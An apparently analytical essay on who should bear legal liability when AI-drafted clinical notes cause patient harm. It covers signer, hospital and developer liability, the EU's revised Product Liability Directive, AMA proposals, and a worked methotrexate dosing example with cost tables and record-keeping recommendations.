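| Option | Who gains a reason to prevent errors | Compensation for the patient | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer alone pays | The signer, who may control neither the time nor the software | Limited to the signer's insurance and savings | Needless tests and fewer people willing to sign |
| Employer pays | The employer, which sets the workload and buys the software | Usually secure | Monitoring software that the employer can't inspect |
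| Developer pays, under product liability | The developer | Secure only if the patient can prove a defect and the developer can pay | Expert witnesses and higher prices |
| All three share | All three, each in proportion to its share | Secure if one party must cover another that can't pay | Disputes over the shares |
| Compulsory insurance | The insured party, if premiums reflect its record | More secure | Premiums and administration |
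| Protection for signers who completed a defined review | The signer, up to the point of completing the review | Depends on who pays instead | Proving that the review took place |

Compulsory insurance and protection for signers don't settle who pays, so lawmakers have to combine them with another option. Protection alone would leave some patients without compensation.

One advantage of holding the employer liable, rather than the signer or developer, is that hospitals typically decide how many drafts each doctor handles and which product writes them, and can test both choices by planting errors. A large hospital can also usually pay damages. But hospitals can't repair the software, and if hundreds of them each have to discover the same fault, they will waste a lot of effort that the developer could have saved them.

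Contracts can shift losses away from the party the law holds liable. In an indemnity clause, one party promises to cover another's losses. A hospital that indemnifies a developer pays for errors it can't fix, and the developer loses much of its reason to fix them. *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a guide by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, however, expects healthcare providers to require indemnities from developers for lawsuits and penalties over biased AI outputs.

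A doctor in a small practice has less bargaining power than a hospital and may not know what the contract contains. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), an opinion article on a medical website, describes developers' terms of service as effectively a list of the checks, records and supervision they expect from clinicians. Most clinicians click past the terms. After a patient is injured, the developer could use them to show that the doctor broke the agreement.

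Developers sometimes accept liability voluntarily. Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if copyright owners sue them over material its AI generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to preventing infringements, since it will have to pay for them. A scribe company could make a similar promise about wrong doses. Hospitals should probably be suspicious of a company that advertises high accuracy but won't cover the errors it claims are extremely rare.

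### The EU's new rules on defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. De Chiara and colleagues explain that it explicitly counts software and AI systems as products and imposes strict liability, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The 1985 directive still applies to earlier products, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers software.

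The injured person still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but the directive makes this easier. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is at least likely.

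Under two other provisions, a manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, and it can't reduce the compensation it owes because someone else, such as a hurried doctor, contributed to the harm. A licence that leaves the final decision to the doctor therefore doesn't by itself defeat the patient's claim. After compensating the patient, the manufacturer may try to recover part of the money from the doctor or hospital under national law.

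The developer's liability will depend largely on what courts consider a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Every AI scribe makes mistakes, and a developer could argue that a product sold as a source of drafts for doctors to check is as safe as anyone should expect. The patient could reply that the test takes account of reasonably foreseeable use, and that everyone in the industry can foresee doctors skimming drafts. I expect this argument in many of the early cases, because without it the developer's instructions to "review carefully" would largely shift the blame to the doctor.

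The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though EU countries can exclude this defence. A developer that already had reports of the same error could hardly use this defence.

The EU has withdrawn a companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which De Chiara and colleagues say would have introduced a presumption of fault for those who operate AI. A European patient suing the hospital or the doctor therefore still relies mainly on national negligence law, and some patients may now find it easier to sue the developer.

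### What the American Medical Association wants

AMA principles from 2023 committed it to lobbying for limits on physicians' liability for AI. It also objected to the 2024 guidance from the Federation of State Medical Boards. Ehrenfeld told Law360 that the guidance would make the physician "solely liable" for harm, whereas the AMA favoured "shared liability". Ehrenfeld overstated the guidance's effect, because it concerns professional duties and doesn't decide who compensates a patient. But Glenn Cohen, a Harvard health law professor, was surprised by its emphasis on physicians. He suggested that hospitals should bear some liability if they buy or introduce AI badly, and also pointed to developers.

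On 29 October 2026, the AMA published a fuller framework, calling for "clear accountability". It gives separate responsibilities to physicians, developers, and the healthcare organisations that deploy AI, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). The AMA mainly argues that physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when so much of the development and deployment is outside their control. This is Elish's point, made on behalf of physicians, the people in the crumple zone. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets developers' indemnity clauses.

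In November, the AMA turned to legislation. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, lists its demands:

- Federal and state laws should protect physicians from liability when an AI product injures a patient although the physician used it as intended.
- Hospitals, insurers and technology companies that require the use of a particular AI product should be responsible for the harmful errors that result.
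- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data.

The demand about compulsory use is the strongest, because it puts liability on whoever decided that the AI would be used. It needs a broad definition of "require", though, because a hospital could call its AI scribe optional while scheduling so many appointments that no doctor can keep up without it.

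Insurance protects patients when a developer can't pay damages, and disclosing performance data would help buyers and insurers tell good products from bad ones. "Adequate" insurance is harder to define for a product used in hundreds of hospitals, because one fault can injure many patients at once.

Protecting physicians who use AI "as intended" is risky because the developer normally defines the intended use. If the instructions require doctors to verify every statement in every draft, almost no doctor will qualify for protection. If they require no review, a doctor could sign unread drafts and still be safe from a lawsuit. Lawmakers would do better to define the review themselves, or let a professional body do it, and to list checks that someone can later confirm were done.

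The AMA also wants physicians to stay in charge. In June 2026, it adopted a policy that AI tools must work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician", according to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. There is some tension between directing a tool and not being liable for it. The AMA can reasonably answer that a doctor may control when to use a tool without being able to verify its inputs, as in its example of a plausible AI recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results. But the argument for protecting doctors is weak where they can verify the inputs and don't.

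### Objections from developers, hospitals and patients

Developers can fairly object that they don't see the patient, choose the reviewer or decide how long the review lasts. So far, some have relied on their contracts instead. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies which design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. The Alabama result doesn't contradict him, since US courts decide these cases state by state, but a developer can't count on the same result elsewhere.

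Industry also argues that heavier duties slow innovation. AdvaMed, the medical device trade group, wants US regulators to keep their current methods of evaluating generative AI devices and to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. AdvaMed is objecting to regulation rather than to paying for harm. A company that doesn't want a regulator to prescribe its monitoring has a reason to prefer liability, which lets it choose its own method. De Chiara and colleagues add that developer liability can increase or reduce the use of AI, so its effect on innovation isn't obvious.

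Hospitals generally want developers to monitor the systems' performance, because they find it hard to identify flaws in a "black box". This is a good argument for faults inside the software, but it doesn't excuse a hospital from measuring how often its own signers catch errors, which it can do without seeing inside the software.

Patients have the most to lose from a liability shield for physicians, because it removes the defendant who is easiest to identify. Malpractice payments for physicians fell when states ended the supervision of nurse practitioners, probably in part for a similar reason. A patient who can sue only a software company has a harder case. In an article on the news site Medical Brief, Cohen warns that patients may struggle to find out how an AI product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, and prove that the product caused the harm. Defendants may also blame one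 another or have contracts that shift liability between them.

A lawyer for an injured patient could therefore accept protecting doctors from liability only if another party were clearly liable instead. The simplest arrangement lets the patient claim the full amount from either the hospital or the developer and leaves those two to dispute their shares. This would keep the patient out of the dispute, but it would probably raise the price of the software and of care.

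### One wrong dose under each rule

In a hypothetical case, a hospital sends a doctor 175 AI-drafted notes in a seven-hour day, which leaves 2.4 minutes for each, although a proper check takes five. One patient takes methotrexate, an arthritis drug, once a week, but his draft note lists it as once a day. The doctor signs the note, a colleague prescribes from it, and the daily doses injure the patient, who is owed $400,000. The developer had received 40 reports of drafts listing weekly drugs as daily, but had neither fixed the fault nor warned its customers.

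The hospital might argue that the doctor would have missed the error even with more time. Suppose that, in tests with planted errors of this type, doctors catch 35% in 2.4 minutes and 80% in five. Of 100 such errors, they would miss 65 at the hospital's pace and 20 with enough time. If doctors would also catch in five minutes anything they catch in 2.4, then the time limit caused 45 of the 65 misses, or 69%, which is enough to meet the more-likely-than-not standard. If the catch rates had been 30% and 50%, the figure would have been only 29%, and the patient might have lost this part of the case even though the hospital had been just as careless.

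The rules would divide the bill as follows, before insurance. For shared liability, suppose a court assigns 10% to the doctor, 40% to the hospital and 50% to the developer.

| Rule | Doctor pays | Hospital pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer alone | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Employer | $0 | $400,000 | $0 |
| Developer | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Shared | $40,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| Developer, with compulsory insurance | $0 | $0 | $400,000, through its insurer |
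| Developer, but only if the signer completed a five-minute review | $400,000 | $0 | $0 |

The last row is perverse because the doctor loses the protection when the hospital made the review impossible. De Chiara and colleagues' version of conditional liability would have the same result, since their expert has no employer. A rule that protects signers who complete a defined review should therefore make employers pay when they don't allow enough time for that review.

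To see what each party would change, suppose the hospital's doctors sign 100,000 drafts a year, 20 of which contain this error. If one uncaught error in four causes a $400,000 injury, each uncaught error costs $100,000 on average. If doctors spend 2.4 minutes on each draft, they miss 13 errors, which cost $1.3 million a year. Spending five minutes reduces this to four errors and $400,000.

| Precaution | Cost | Harm prevented at this hospital each year |
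|---|---|---|
| Hospital allows five minutes for every draft | $867,000 a year | $900,000 |
| Hospital allows five minutes only for the 2,000 drafts that mention a weekly drug | $17,000 a year | $900,000 |
| Developer removes 90% of these errors | $300,000 once | $1,170,000 |

If **the signer alone** pays, the doctor can check weekly drugs first, complain about the pace, or refuse to sign, but can't take any of the precautions in the table. The hospital and developer can take them, but save nothing by doing so unless doctors leave or customers complain.

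**If the hospital pays for the harm**, it has a strong reason to find the $17,000 precaution, which prevents as much of this harm as spending five minutes checking every draft. It would also change supplier or press the developer to fix the fault, though that pressure might fail if the fault matters less to other customers.

**A liable developer** would repair the software for every hospital that uses it. With 50 similar hospitals, a $300,000 repair would prevent $58.5 million of harm a year. But the hospital would keep its 2.4-minute limit, because the developer would pay for the errors. That is a problem if the software makes other errors that only a careful reader can catch.

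Shared liability gives each party some reason to act, but less than if it bore the whole cost. With a 40% share, the hospital would save $360,000 a year by preventing $900,000 of harm. It would still spend $17,000 on the targeted check, but not $867,000 on five minutes for every draft. The developer's 50% share gives it ample reason to pay for the repair. An insurer would also have a reason to act, and could do so by asking for the 40 reports and making the repair a condition of cover.

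The most sensible division in this case is to let the patient recover full damages from either the hospital or the developer, require the developer to carry insurance, and have the two split the cost according to what each could have prevented. The doctor should pay only for failures within their control. They should pay nothing if the log shows that they used the full 2.4 minutes and made the checks the hospital had specified, but should pay a share if they signed after eight seconds or ignored a warning about weekly drugs.

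If the developer had warned the hospital and the hospital hadn't told its doctors, the hospital should pay more of the damages. A sentence buried in the notes to a software update shouldn't count as a warning, because hospital staff may never see it.

### Records that show who could have prevented the error

A court can divide the cost this way only if it has evidence about each party's choices, and much of that evidence is lost unless a contract or law requires someone to keep it.

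| Question | Record | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|
| How long did the doctor have? | Daily queue, staffing rota, workload limits and any complaints about the pace | Hospital |
| How long does a proper check take? | Results of planted-error tests at different speeds | Hospital |
| What did the doctor check? | Audit log, attestation, and the draft beside the signed note | Hospital |
| What did the software produce, and from what? | Recording, input data, original draft and software version | Hospital and developer |
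| What did the developer know, and when? | Dated error reports, test results and decisions about repairs | Developer |
| Whom did the developer warn? | Warnings, with proof of who received them | Developer and hospital |
| Who agreed to pay? | Indemnity clauses and insurance policies | All parties |
| Did the error injure the patient? | Prescriptions, pharmacy records and later test results | Hospital and pharmacy |

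The doctor signs the note but holds almost none of these records. An employment contract should therefore give signers access to the logs of their own reviews and to the workload figures for the days they did them. It should also let signers record, without penalty, that they didn't have enough time. Without such a record, a hospital could claim that it never knew the time limit was too short.

The hospital's contract should require the developer to report confirmed error types to every customer within a fixed number of days. It should also require the developer to keep each version's test results, because a patient may sue years after the visit, by which time the developer could have replaced the software many times. The contract should say how long both sides must store the original drafts and recordings. Storing recordings creates a privacy risk, so the hospital might keep most of them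 only briefly and preserve the relevant ones as soon as anyone reports an injury.
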